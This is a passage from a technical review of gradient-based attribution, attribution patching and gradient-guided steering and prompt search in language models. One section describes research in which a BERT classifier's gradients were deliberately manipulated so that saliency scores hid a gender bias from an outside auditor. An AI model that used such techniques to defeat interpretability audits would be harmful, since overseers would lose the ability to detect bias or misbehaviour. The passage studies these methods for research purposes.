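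If curvature causes the errors, a score could include it. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian et al., 2026) combines three quantities: how much information attention carries from a token to the output, the curvature around the token's embedding, and the change in the predicted probabilities when the token is masked. It estimates the curvature with Hessian-vector products, which show how the gradient changes along a chosen direction without computing the whole Hessian. The directions are random, so this term measures curvature in general, not along the step to any particular replacement.

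HETA beat every other method in its paper's tests, but this is weak evidence for using curvature. HETA also masks each token, which already measures an exact effect, so the good results may not come from the curvature term. The tests of whether the scores reflect the model's behaviour also use the measures that reward keeping more text.

Another test pairs an irrelevant story with a passage that contains the answer to a question. It subtracts the total score on the story from the total score on important words in the passage. The scores add up to 1 and HETA's are never negative, so HETA's result can't exceed 1. But its reported results are between 4.25 and 5.10, so either the scaling or the test itself must differ from the description.

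Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid gradients and unnatural inputs altogether. They compare the probability of the response $r$ given the real prompt $p$ with its average probability over all possible tokens at position $i$:

$$A_i = \log \frac{\Pr(r \mid p)}{\sum_b \Pr(b \mid \text{rest of } p)\,\Pr(r \mid p \text{ with } b \text{ at } i)}.$$

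The weights are the model's probabilities for each token $b$ given the rest of the prompt, so plausible replacements count most. Computing the full sum takes a forward pass for every token in the vocabulary at every position, which is the computation that gradients were supposed to avoid.

Even an exact score can be low for a token the model relies on heavily, because the score measures what the token adds to the rest of the prompt, not whether the model uses it. If the rest of the prompt makes a token 99% probable, the formula can't give it a score above about 0.01.

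### A model with misleading gradients

The errors described so far arise by accident, but Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) showed in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* that a developer could also create them on purpose, for example to hide a bias from an outside auditor.

They trained a small second network to have large gradients at chosen words while giving nearly equal probabilities to all the answers, whatever the text. They then added its outputs to those of an ordinary BERT classifier. To make the addition harder to spot, they merged the two networks' weights layer by layer into one network the same size as a standard larger version of BERT.

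The second network barely affected the predictions, which matched the original model's 99% of the time for sentiment and 98% for whether one sentence follows from another. Its gradients swamped the original ones, however. When they trained it to emphasise the first word, the share of sentiment examples in which that word had the highest score changed as follows:

| Score | Original model | Altered model |
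|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 8.3% | 99.5% |
| SmoothGrad | 7.9% | 98.3% |
| Integrated gradients | 2.2% | 2.8% |

Another test used a classifier trained to tell surgeons' biographies from physicians', with data that encouraged it to rely on gender. In the original model, pronouns such as "he" and "her" had gradient scores 15% above the average token's. In the altered model, their scores were 56% below average, so an auditor who relied on these scores could have missed the bias. Integrated gradients still scored the pronouns 54% above average.

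Wang, Tuyls and colleagues attribute this resistance to integrated gradients giving the same scores to any two models with identical outputs on all inputs. But the plain gradient has that property too. A better explanation is that the second network's output hardly changes between the baseline and the text, so its steep slopes must nearly cancel along the path. The sine wave added to the loss earlier would cancel in the same way. SmoothGrad also averages gradients, but perhaps over too small a region for the slopes to cancel.

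Integrated gradients can also be manipulated. When the developers also fine-tuned the original classifier to have small gradients, the first word got the highest integrated-gradients score in 47.8% of the sentiment examples. The same change had much less effect on the sentence-pair task, where the first word scored highest in 5.6% of examples.

The experiment shows that a model can predict well and still have uninformative gradients, but it doesn't suggest that ordinary training produces gradients this misleading. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues recommend using several very different methods, including some that don't use gradients, because a developer may find it harder to manipulate the results of them all.

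### The limits of complete and linear scores

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some scores can fail even when the developer is honest. Their main theorem covers any method that satisfies completeness and linearity. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of functions that each take one input, each input's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a popular method that averages an input's effect over many combinations of the other inputs.

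The theorem considers someone who uses the score to choose between two descriptions of how the output changes near the current input, such as "rising" and "falling". It makes two assumptions:

- The input can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside the range that the person is asking about.
- The possible models include ones that combine either behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise-linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size can usually do this.

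Under these assumptions, the score can't guarantee better results than random guessing. The proof constructs two models that behave differently near the input but have the same score. For example, with a single input $x$, let the baseline be 0 and the current value 2. One model computes $x/2$, and the other computes $2x$ up to $x = 1$ and $3 - x$ after that. Both outputs go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the current value, so every complete method gives both a score of 1, even though increasing $x$ slightly from 2 raises the first output and lowers the second.

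Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages, because this result is a worst case and scores may be more reliable on trained models. In a family of simple curves with one random coefficient, any complete and linear score has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, but none on text, and used the scores to predict whether the output would rise with an input and whether it was sensitive to that input. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images.

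For text, the theorem casts doubt on only some uses of integrated gradients. If every other token is held fixed, a token's score gives the exact effect of replacing it with the baseline. The score doesn't determine the effect of a different replacement, which is usually what a red-teamer wants to know. The theorem assumes continuous inputs, but Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof also works for discrete inputs with more than a few possible values.

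They also prove that the plain gradient can reliably detect whether an output is sensitive to a small enough change in an input. This is little help with tokens, because swapping a token for even its nearest replacement may be too large a change.

They instead define the question precisely and run the model many times. In one example, they ask whether an output changes by more than 1% when any of ten pixels changes by 5%. If the output can't change faster than its inputs, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect this over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. For one token and a few specific replacements, a few forward passes would give the exact effects.

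When two inputs carry the same information, equally good models may rely on either one, so even an exactly measured ranking that is correct for one model can be wrong after retraining. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that, for such inputs, no method can at once rank every pair, reflect what each model relies on, and stay the same across equally good models.

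## Attribution patching inside the model

Saliency scores cover only the input tokens. To learn how a model gets from a token to an output, researchers study which components in between carry the effect of a change in the text. They can measure each component's effect exactly, or estimate all the effects at once from a gradient. In small models doing both is practical, so this work provides some of the most direct comparisons between first-order estimates and exact effects.

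### Exchanging one activation at a time

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP\**, study the sentence "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to", which a good model continues with "Jessica". They pair it with a copy in which "Ashley" replaces the second "Michael". Michael could now receive the drink too, so "Jessica" becomes less likely. The two prompts differ in one token, and activation patching shows which components pass that difference on to the output:

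1. Run the model on both prompts and record all the activations.
2. Run it on the first prompt again, but replace one component's activation with its value from the second prompt.
3. Measure how much the log-probability of "Jessica" changes. This is the component's exact effect.
4. Put the original activation back and repeat with the next component.

A component can be an attention head, a whole layer or a single neuron in one of the MLP layers, which alternate with attention layers and process each position separately. Each exchange takes one forward pass. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, so measuring them all would take as many forward passes.

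Attribution patching needs only two forward passes and one backward pass. Write $a$ for a component's activation on the first prompt, $a'$ for its activation on the second, and $M$ for the output as a function of that activation. The exact effect and its first-order estimate are then

$$M(a') - M(a) \approx \nabla_a M \cdot \delta, \qquad \delta = a' - a.$$

The two forward passes provide $\delta$ for every component, and the backward pass provides every gradient.

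This is the token-swap formula with a different step. In a token search, the step is the difference between two embeddings. Here, it is the difference $\delta$ that the researcher's chosen token edit produces at each component. The two formulas are identical when the component is the embedding of the changed token. At positions before the changed token, both the estimate and the exact effect are zero, because later tokens can't affect earlier positions in a left-to-right model and $\delta$ is therefore zero. Everywhere else, the length of the step depends on how strongly the component responds to the edit.

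Researchers can also patch in the other direction, from the first prompt into the second. The estimate then uses the gradient at the second prompt, so it can have quite different errors.

### Connections in a small model

A circuit is a small part of a network that accounts for most of the network's performance on one task. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, used edge attribution patching to find circuits. This method estimates the effects of connections between components rather than of the components themselves. For each connection, they multiplied the change in the sending component's output by the gradient at the receiving component's input. They then kept the connections with the largest estimates.

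Syed and colleagues compared the estimates with exact effects in a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions. The estimates accounted for only 27% of the variation in the exact effects ($R^2 = 0.27$). The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, which they took to mean that the estimates were about twice as large as the exact effects.

Noise alone could also produce that slope. In an ordinary regression of exact effects on estimates, the slope is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of their spreads. The correlation here is $\sqrt{0.27}$, or 0.52, so the spreads must have been almost equal. Overall, the estimates were about the right size, but many large ones belonged to the wrong connections. Still, some connections had estimates that were much too large. When Syed and colleagues gradually moved the activation on one of these connections to its new value, the effect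 rose at first and then levelled off, while the linear estimate kept rising.

Even so, the estimates were good at finding circuits. Syed and colleagues compared edge attribution patching with ACDC, a much slower method that removes connections according to their exact effects, on three tasks whose circuits researchers had already worked out by hand. Edge attribution patching recovered the known circuit better on two of the three. Using it to discard most connections and then running ACDC on the rest worked better than using it alone. As in token search, the estimate was more useful for making a shortlist than for measuring effects. Syed and colleagues point out that the known circuits are an imperfect standard, because people can make mistakes when working them out.

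### Components that the estimate misses

Kramár and colleagues use attribution patching the way GCG uses the token gradient. They rank all components by estimated effect and then measure the top ones exactly, so the main risk is again missing an important component because it ranks too low to be measured. They found two common causes of such misses and developed a fix for each.

The first cause is saturated attention. In the earlier example, an attention weight changed by −0.96, but the gradient predicted a change of only −0.14. If the output rises by 2 for each unit of that weight, plain attribution patching estimates an effect of −0.28. The remedy is to recompute the attention weights exactly with the patched activation and use the gradient only for the rest of the network, which gives about −1.9. Doing this for all the activations that determine attention weights takes less computation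 than two forward passes.

The second cause is cancellation between two routes to the output, so small errors can make the estimated total far too small. GradDrop addresses this by running one extra backward pass for each layer, with the gradient through that layer blocked. If one route contributes +10 and another −9, blocking the second leaves an estimate of +10. GradDrop averages the absolute values of these estimates, so the component gets a higher score than the original total of +1.

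AtP\* combines the two remedies. Kramár and colleagues tested it on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters and counted how many forward passes each method needed to find the components with the largest exact effects. Plain attribution patching beat every alternative that didn't use gradients, and AtP\* beat plain attribution patching. On a prompt pair about cities and countries, most of the improvement for attention components came from the attention remedy. GradDrop helped less with averages over many prompts, because routes that cancel on one prompt often don't cancel on another.

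They also tried a pair of unrelated text fragments, and the estimates were only somewhat less useful. This suggests that attribution patching doesn't depend on carefully matched prompts.

AtP\* can still miss important components, so Kramár and colleagues suggest a statistical check. It patches random groups of components outside the shortlist and compares the effects of groups that contain a given component with the effects of those that don't. With enough groups, this gives an upper limit on the effect of any missed component, at a chosen confidence level. The check assumes that the effects of different components are roughly additive.

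### The size of the errors

Zhang and Wang (2026) report the broadest measurements in *When Attribution Patching Lies*. They tested five families of models, with up to 9 billion parameters, on three tasks. The first was the name task above, the second was to complete a factual statement, and the third was to end a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1743 to the year 17" with a later year. For the name task they swapped names, and for the others they replaced one token with a random one.

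Their main measure covers the five components with the largest exact effects. It is the average error of the five estimates, divided by the range of exact effects over all components. If exact effects run from −0.2 to 0.8 and the five estimates are wrong by 0.2 on average, the error is 20%. The results for the 14 combinations of model and task were:

| Task | Combinations | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Names | 5 | 15–22% |
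| Years | 4 | 7–44% |
| Facts | 5 | 42–69% |

The lowest figure, 7%, is doubtful because it comes from Gemma-2-2B on the year task. According to a footnote, this task doesn't work with Gemma's tokenizer, which splits two-digit numbers into separate tokens. The next lowest figure is 15%.

The errors did not clearly grow with model size. On the name task, the error was 18% for GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and 20% for Llama-3.1-8B. Errors were larger on the fact task than on the name task, perhaps because a random token changes the activations more than a different name does, though the tasks differ in other ways too.

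Most attention heads had much smaller errors. Across all heads and prompts, the median relative error was 4% to 7% in the four models for which Zhang and Wang report it. The estimate therefore works well for a typical head but less well for the few heads that matter most to an explanation.

This can distort a circuit. For example, head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 detects repeated tokens, which helps the model identify Michael as the name that appears twice. Its exact effect was 0.765, the seventh largest of the model's 144 heads, but its estimated effect was only 0.174, which ranked 27th. A researcher who kept the top 20 heads by estimated effect would have left it out. The other 19 heads in the exact top 20 were also in the estimated top 20.

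Zhang and Wang compared whole rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. It ranged from 0.35 for Pythia-410M on names (about 68% of pairs in the right order) to 0.72 for Gemma-2-2B on facts (about 86%). Yet Gemma's error on facts for the top five heads was 52%, so a fairly good ranking can come with poor estimates of size.

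The accuracy of the estimates can also vary between models that do similar jobs. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) compared two models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They edited the instruction, for example by changing "left" to "right", and patched the part of each model that generates the movements. The estimates closely followed the exact effects in GR00T N1.7 but not in π0.5, so a check on one model is weak evidence about another.

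### Where the error arises

Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error comes from the network after the patched component, not from the component's own nonlinearity. When they corrected the estimate for an MLP neuron using the curvature of its activation function, the error exceeded 750%, which was worse than with no correction. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times larger than the neuron's own, and the two were almost uncorrelated.

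For attention heads, the later network has to be the source, because Zhang and Wang patch a head's output, after the softmax. For neurons, their own figures point the other way. Exchanging a neuron's value before its activation function has the same exact effect as exchanging it afterwards, but the estimates differ:

| Model | Median error, patched before the activation function | Median error, patched after it |
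|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 35% | 4% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 35% | 6% |

Most of the error disappears when the gradient skips the neuron's own activation function, so that function must cause most of it. The curvature at the starting point may fail to predict this error because the step is long, as with the saturated sigmoid. Kramár and colleagues avoid the problem by patching neurons after the activation function, which takes no extra computation.

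### Checking and correcting with curvature

The first term that attribution patching leaves out is the curvature term of the Taylor expansion, $\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$. Zhang and Wang compare its size with that of the first-order estimate to get a reliability score:

$$\tilde R = \frac{\left|\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H \delta\right|}{\left|\nabla_a M \cdot \delta\right|}.$$

A score near 0 suggests the estimate is sound, and a score of 1 means the curvature term is as large as the estimate. In the toy example from the start, token A has a score of 0. Token B has a score of 2.7, because its estimate was −3 and its curvature term was +8.

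The score needs only a Hessian-vector product. The program computes the gradient, takes its dot product with $\delta$, and differentiates the result in a second backward pass. This gives $H\delta$, whose dot product with $\delta$ is the curvature along the step.

Zhang and Wang tested the score on 3,600 attention heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. To detect estimates that were wrong by more than 50%, they suggest flagging any component with a score above 0.3. This threshold flagged 40% of all components and caught 89% of the bad estimates, but only 36% of the flagged components had bad estimates. These figures imply that about 16% of all estimates were bad, as were about 3% of the unflagged ones. The score is therefore better for identifying safe estimates than wrong ones.

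Adding the curvature term corrects the leading error. For the GPT-2 head that ranked 27th, which had a reliability score of 1.32, the correction raised the estimate from 0.174 to 0.404 and moved the head up to 12th. The corrected estimate was still only about half the exact effect.

When the step is long, a single correction can overshoot. The multi-step version divides the step into $K$ equal parts and computes the gradient and curvature again at the start of each:

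$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\left[\nabla M(a_k)\cdot s + \tfrac12\, s^\top H(a_k)\,s\right], \qquad s = \frac{\delta}{K}, \quad a_k = a + ks.$$

If the curvature changes smoothly, the bound on the remaining error falls with the square of $K$. The sigmoid function shows how a single correction can help or harm:

| Input moves | Gradient | One correction | Five steps | Exact effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 4 to −4 | −0.14 | −0.69 | −0.98 | −0.96 |
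| From 2 to −6 | −0.84 | −3.40 | −0.91 | −0.88 |

In the second row, the gradient estimate happened to be nearly right, and the correction made it much worse. The reliability score there is about 3, so it would have flagged a good estimate as unreliable.

The same thing happened to Pythia-410M on the name task, where one correction raised the error from 22% to 47% and five steps brought it down to 18%. These are some of the results, using the error for the top five components:

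| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | – |
| GPT-2, years | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% | 33.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% | 63.9% |

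The correction reduced the error in 13 of the 14 combinations, but it barely helped on facts. This is puzzling because both the multi-step method and integrated gradients should approach the exact effect as the steps get shorter, yet on facts they agree closely with each other and remain far from the exact effects. Zhang and Wang don't explain this. The function may change too sharply for either method to estimate the effect accurately, but then the two methods would probably disagree more. The estimates and the exact measurements may instead come from patching slightly different things, in which case much of the reported error on facts doesn't come from the linear approximation.

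### What the corrections cost

A single correction takes little time if one calculation covers all components. On Pythia-410M, it took 2.2 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.8 seconds for plain attribution patching. But as Zhang and Wang describe it, the calculation multiplies the second derivatives by the steps of all components together. Each component's result would then include its interactions with all the others, which activation patching of that component alone doesn't measure.

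Treating each component separately avoids this problem but can take longer than measuring the exact effect. Zhang and Wang count ten backward passes per head for the five-step version, whereas activation patching needs one forward pass. They estimate that integrated gradients with ten steps would take about 25 days on one graphics processor for each task on Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads. Activation patching needs about a thirtieth of that computation, or roughly 20 hours. A single correction took them between 2.4 and 28.7 hours on the larger models. For attention heads, a researcher might therefore do just as well to measure the exact effects. The corrections are more useful for neurons, because there are far too many to measure.

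A faster alternative is to move all the activations together. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) does this by combining edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. It averages the gradients at steps along a straight path between the two prompts' embeddings, so ten steps take ten times as long as one, however many connections the model has. As *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains, this helps where the gradient at the first prompt is close to zero. It also makes KL divergence usable as the output measure, since the gradient of KL divergence is zero at the first prompt but generally not elsewhere on the path. *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that the estimate can then use the same measure as the test, because researchers often judge the finished circuit by its KL divergence from the full model.

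When all the activations move at once, the average gradient for one connection also depends on the values the other activations take along the path. Taking more steps therefore doesn't bring the estimate closer to the exact effect of changing that connection alone.

### Learning the error from a few measurements

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, correct the estimates without computing curvature. Their method, Guided-AP, relies on the tendency of many components' errors to have the same sign on a single prompt. A few exact measurements can therefore show how far to shift the other estimates.

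The method ranks the components by estimated effect, divides them into eight equal groups and measures the exact effect of a few from each group. It adds the median error of this sample to every unmeasured estimate, then uses its remaining exact measurements on the components with the largest estimates. The sample has to include components from across the ranking. When Zhang, Zheng and Wang instead used the median error of the top-ranked components, adding it to the other estimates made them less accurate in eight of nine tests.

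With 256 exact measurements per layer, Guided-AP had a 17% to 26% lower average error for neurons in Gemma-2-9B than the comparison method, which used the same running time to measure more of the top-ranked neurons. In Qwen3-32B, the error was 14% to 18% lower. These gains are modest, and the error was already small. In Gemma, Guided-AP's errors added up to about 1% of the total effect, and the comparison method's must have added up to between about 0.9% and 1.6%. Both methods found nearly all of the ten most important neurons.

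The second version of Guided-AP corrects its estimates using errors measured on earlier prompts. If a component's estimate is usually too low by a similar amount, its average error on a few measured prompts can correct the estimate of its average effect on thousands of new ones. For factual statements, this reduced the error in average effects by 75% to 79% in two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Simply averaging the effects from the same measurements gave errors 6 to 15 times as large as those left after the correction.

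But on the name task, the learned correction made estimates of average effects in Qwen2.5-7B 52% less accurate. Zhang, Zheng and Wang suspect that the measured prompts were unrepresentative, because the method measures a component mainly on prompts where the component's estimated effect is large. They project that, where the correction did help, a researcher would need to analyse 500 to 2,700 prompts before it saved any computation.

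### Replacing the gradient

Other methods change the rules of the backward pass. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) treats some factors in the network as constants, including the divisors in normalisation layers and part of each activation function. This resembles the linear map that Golden built by freezing parts of a model. Whether the gradient or the frozen slope is more accurate depends on the patch. In the earlier example of $x^2$ at $x = 3$, the gradient of 6 was more accurate for a small change, but the frozen slope of 3 is exact if the patch sets $x$ to 0.

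On 100 name-task prompts, RelP usually agreed better with the exact effects. The table shows correlations for some of the models, where 1 is perfect:

| Model | MLP outputs: gradient | MLP outputs: RelP | Attention outputs: gradient | Attention outputs: RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.962 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.461 | 0.965 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.956 |
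| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.395 | 0.569 |

The very low correlations for MLP outputs in GPT-2 may be due to a few bad estimates. Estimates for the first MLP layer of GPT-2 Small are known to be inaccurate, and one large outlier can greatly lower this kind of correlation. The MLP outputs are also outputs of whole layers, which tend to change more than a single neuron does. RelP was weakest on Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, so the results don't show that it would work well on much larger ones. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also tested only simple tasks with a one-token answer.

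Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, question whether the exact effect of a single component is the right thing to estimate. Suppose an attention head divides its attention equally between two positions that hold the same information. Removing either one doesn't change the output, because the softmax moves the attention to the other, but removing both does. The exact effect of each is zero, and so is the gradient, although the model depends on the pair. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair and found it in every input they examined.

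Their method, GIM, tries to estimate what would happen if such components changed together. It makes three changes to the backward pass:

- It computes the softmax gradient as if attention were spread more evenly, so that positions with the same information no longer cancel out.
- It treats the divisors in normalisation layers as constants, as RelP does.
- It halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two quantities that both depend on the same input. In the $x^2$ example, this turns the slope of 6 into 3.

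### Which measure should decide

GIM looks much better or much worse than attribution patching depending on the test. Zhang and Wang compared GIM's scores with the exact effects of single heads. For the top five heads, GIM was less accurate than plain attribution patching in 12 of 13 combinations. But in a separate comparison over all heads of Pythia-410M, GIM reduced the error from 4.4% to 2.6%.

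Edin and colleagues instead tested the circuits that the scores produce. They used a standard benchmark that keeps the connections with the highest scores, replaces the rest with activations from another prompt, and measures how well the circuit performs as its size varies. Averaged over 11 combinations of model and task, the result was 0.27 for random scores, 0.93 for edge attribution patching, 1.56 for the version with integrated gradients, and 2.13 for GIM.

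The multi-step correction also did well on this benchmark, and Zhang and Wang present this as a benefit of more accurate estimates. But exact effects should then do best of all, and they don't. These are the three cases where Edin and colleagues report a score for exact patching of each connection:

| Model and task | Plain estimate | Exact effects | Five-step correction | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
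| GPT-2, names | 1.20 | 2.30 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, names | 0.26 | 1.21 | 1.76 | 2.02 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.33 | 2.47 |

On both Qwen tasks, the five-step correction and GIM score higher than the exact effects that the correction is meant to approximate. Accuracy on single connections therefore can't fully explain a good score on this benchmark.

The benchmark's main measure can also reward circuits for differing from the full model. It compares their performance with the full model's, so a score above 1 means that the circuits did better. A method can achieve this by leaving out components that hurt performance. On the benchmark's second measure, which penalises any difference from the full model, GIM was only about as good as edge attribution patching with integrated gradients.

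Edin and colleagues accept that the right target depends on the question. Someone who plans to disable one head needs to know its individual effect, which activation patching measures directly. A token edit changes many components at once, so even exact individual effects for every component may not add up to the effect of the edit.

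## Steering a model's text or activations with gradients

Attribution patching explains an output a model has already produced. Steering changes the text or activations to make the model produce a desired output. A gradient can help choose the change, but how much its errors matter depends on whether the method then tests the change, corrects for the error or relies on the estimate alone.

### Steering vectors from influential tokens

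Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *GRAINS*, built a method called GrAInS that shifts a language model's activations while the model generates text. It learns the shift from 50 prompts, each with a preferred answer and a worse one, such as a true and a false answer to the same question. The steps are:

1. For each prompt, take the log-probability of the preferred answer minus that of the worse one. Use integrated gradients to score how much each token contributes to this difference.
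2. Replace the three tokens with the highest positive scores with a neutral baseline, run the model again, and record how the activation at the last position changes in each layer. Do the same for the three tokens with the most negative scores.
3. In each layer, find the main direction of these changes across all the prompts, using principal component analysis. Subtract the direction for the negative tokens from the direction for the positive ones to get a steering vector $v$.
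4. During generation, add $\lambda v$ to the activation at every layer and position, then rescale the result to the activation's original length.

The method uses the gradient only in the first step, to choose tokens. The second step measures the changes in activation exactly, and the method does not predict how much the final shift will change the output.

Nguyen and colleagues checked the choice of tokens by removing them. Removing the most negative tokens made the model favour the preferred answer much more, and removing the most positive ones had the opposite effect. The scores therefore had the right sign for these groups of tokens, at least on average.

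They also compared ways of choosing the tokens, using Llama-3.1-8B and three tests of truthfulness, toxicity and faithfulness to a given text:

| How GrAInS chose the tokens | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No steering | 50.1% |
| At random | 52.8% |
| Plain gradient | 55.4% |
| SmoothGrad | 58.2% |
| Integrated gradients | 59.8% |

The plain gradient gave about half the improvement that integrated gradients did. Using the unsteered average of 51.1% from the main results barely changes this ratio. In the token-removal tests by Liu and colleagues, integrated gradients usually did no better than the plain gradient. GrAInS may benefit more from integrated gradients because it treats helpful and harmful tokens separately, so it needs the right signs as well as the right tokens.

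On the truthfulness test, GrAInS raised accuracy from 34.2% to 47.4% for Llama and from 51.4% to 59.9% for Qwen2.5-7B. CAA, a gradient-free method that builds its vector from the difference between activations for good and bad answers, reached 44.6% and 56.7%. CAA also lowered Llama's score on a general knowledge exam from 69.3% to 51.5%, while GrAInS left it almost unchanged at 69.2%.

As Nguyen and colleagues increased the steering strength $\lambda$, Llama's accuracy peaked at $\lambda = 6$ and then fell slightly, while Qwen's was highest at $\lambda = 10$. These peaks show where stronger steering stopped helping, but not where a linear prediction would have failed, because accuracy depends only on which answer the model scores highest, not on the margin. The effect can't stay proportional to $\lambda$, because the rescaling turns the activation towards $v$ without letting it grow. The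 same $\lambda$ also turns a short activation further than a long one, so the values for Llama and Qwen aren't directly comparable.

### Prompts that activate one feature

Steering can also work through the prompt. Cardoso and colleagues, for example, searched for prompts that strongly activate a chosen feature inside Gemma 2 2B. GCG assumes that the gradient predicts the effect of a token swap, which held only loosely in their ranking tests (described earlier), especially for punctuation.

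Plain GCG had a second problem, which better gradients might not solve. Some features respond to a single word, so the search can get stuck on a mediocre prompt if no single swap it tests brings the prompt closer to that word. The starting prompt also mattered. In 62% of cases, starting from a prompt written by the model led to a stronger final activation than starting from random tokens.

Cardoso and colleagues developed ADAPT in response. It starts with a gradient-free beam search that builds several groups of prompts from tokens the model considers likely, then improves the prompts by swapping one token at a time. In about half the rounds, it takes candidate tokens from the gradient's shortlist. In the other half, it takes them from the model's predictions, which can supply the punctuation that the gradient undervalues. The groups compete only partly with each other, so one early success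 can't displace the rest.

ADAPT found a stronger activation than GCG on 70.4% of 486 features from six layers, and a stronger one than a gradient-free beam search on 84.0%. Since ADAPT changes the starting prompts, the candidates and the selection all at once, these figures don't show how much the gradient contributes. GCG and the beam search each beat the other on a large share of the features, which suggests that gradient-based and gradient-free search fail on different features.

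ADAPT measures the exact activation for every candidate, so it never relies on the linear prediction for more than one swap between measurements. Some prompts activated their feature more strongly than any example in a large collection of text. Three people, one of them an author, rated prompts for 60 features by how clearly they showed what the feature responds to, and ADAPT's prompts scored significantly higher than GCG's. GCG's prompts were generally clearer when they activated the feature more strongly, which is some evidence that the searches were finding what the features represent and not just strange inputs that happen to activate them.

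### A model small enough to check every prompt

For a real language model, nobody knows the best prompt, so it is hard to tell how far a search fell short. Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, avoided this problem by using small transformers whose vocabulary is 0 and 1. Each search looks for a prompt that makes the next four tokens follow a chosen pattern. There are only 16 possible continuations, so they could compute each prompt's score exactly. With six-token prompts, they could also score all 64 prompts and see where each search's answer ranked.

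They compared GCG with their own method, Posterior Prefix Tuning (PPT), which does not use gradients through the transformer. The transformers were trained on sequences from many random processes, and they predict by inferring which process probably produced the sequence so far. PPT samples those processes from the model once, then searches for a prompt that would lead the model to infer a process with the wanted behaviour.

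PPT and GCG both found the best prompt for the simpler transformer, which was trained on independent coin flips. The harder transformer was trained on sequences in which each token depends on the one before. On that transformer, when the goal was to match a target process, PPT's six-token prompts usually ranked between first and third out of 64, while GCG's average rank was between 5 and 16.

GCG's poor ranks aren't necessarily caused by inaccurate gradients. Suppose a prompt scores higher the fewer adjacent repeated digits it has, so an alternating prompt like 010101 is best, and the search has reached 010010, which has one repeat. Reaching 010101 takes three flips, and flipping any single digit either moves the repeat or adds more, so even a search that computed each flip's exact effect would find no improvement.

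PPT did much worse on another goal, producing balanced brackets, with 0 as an opening bracket and 1 as a closing one. With 50-token prompts, GCG's prompts led to balanced brackets 61% of the time and PPT's about 2%. PPT optimises a distribution over prompts and then converts it into one prompt, and this last step may be the cause. If an alternating prompt ends on the wrong digit, the continuation will probably start with a closing bracket, which makes balance impossible.

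Sampling for PPT takes about ten million forward passes, compared with 1,024 for scoring all 64 short prompts, although the samples can be reused for any number of goals. PPT also relies on a description of the model that is almost exact for these transformers, but Baker and colleagues acknowledge that it holds at best loosely for real ones. The experiment is therefore most useful as a reminder that a search can test every candidate exactly and still stop well short of the best prompt.

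### Sampling with a correction step

Sometimes a researcher wants a varied set of fluent, on-topic texts rather than the single highest-scoring text. They can give each text $x$ a score $f(x)$, such as its log-probability under a language model plus a bonus for being on topic, and then draw texts with probability proportional to $e^{f(x)}$. The usual method starts from any text and repeatedly proposes small changes, accepting each with a probability chosen so that texts appear in these proportions in the long run.

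Grathwohl, Swersky and colleagues (2021), in *Oops I Took A Gradient*, used the first-order estimate to choose the proposals. Their sampler, Gibbs with Gradients, works like this:

1. Compute the gradient at $x$ and use it to estimate the change in $f$ for every possible single swap.
2. Propose a swap at random, with probability $q(x' \mid x)$ proportional to $e^{\text{estimate}/2}$.
3. Measure $f(x')$ exactly, compute the gradient there too, and accept the swap with probability

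$$\min\left(1,\; e^{f(x')-f(x)}\,\frac{q(x\mid x')}{q(x'\mid x)}\right).$$

The toy vocabulary from the start shows how the last step corrects a bad estimate. Let $f$ be the negative of the loss. From the current token, the sampler proposes token B 73% of the time, because B has the highest gradient estimate. But computing $f$ exactly shows that B is a poor choice, and the sampler accepts it only 0.3% of the time. It proposes A the other 27% of the time and always accepts it. In the long run, the sampler is at B 0.2% of the time, which is the correct share. If it accepted every proposal, it would be there 44% of the time.

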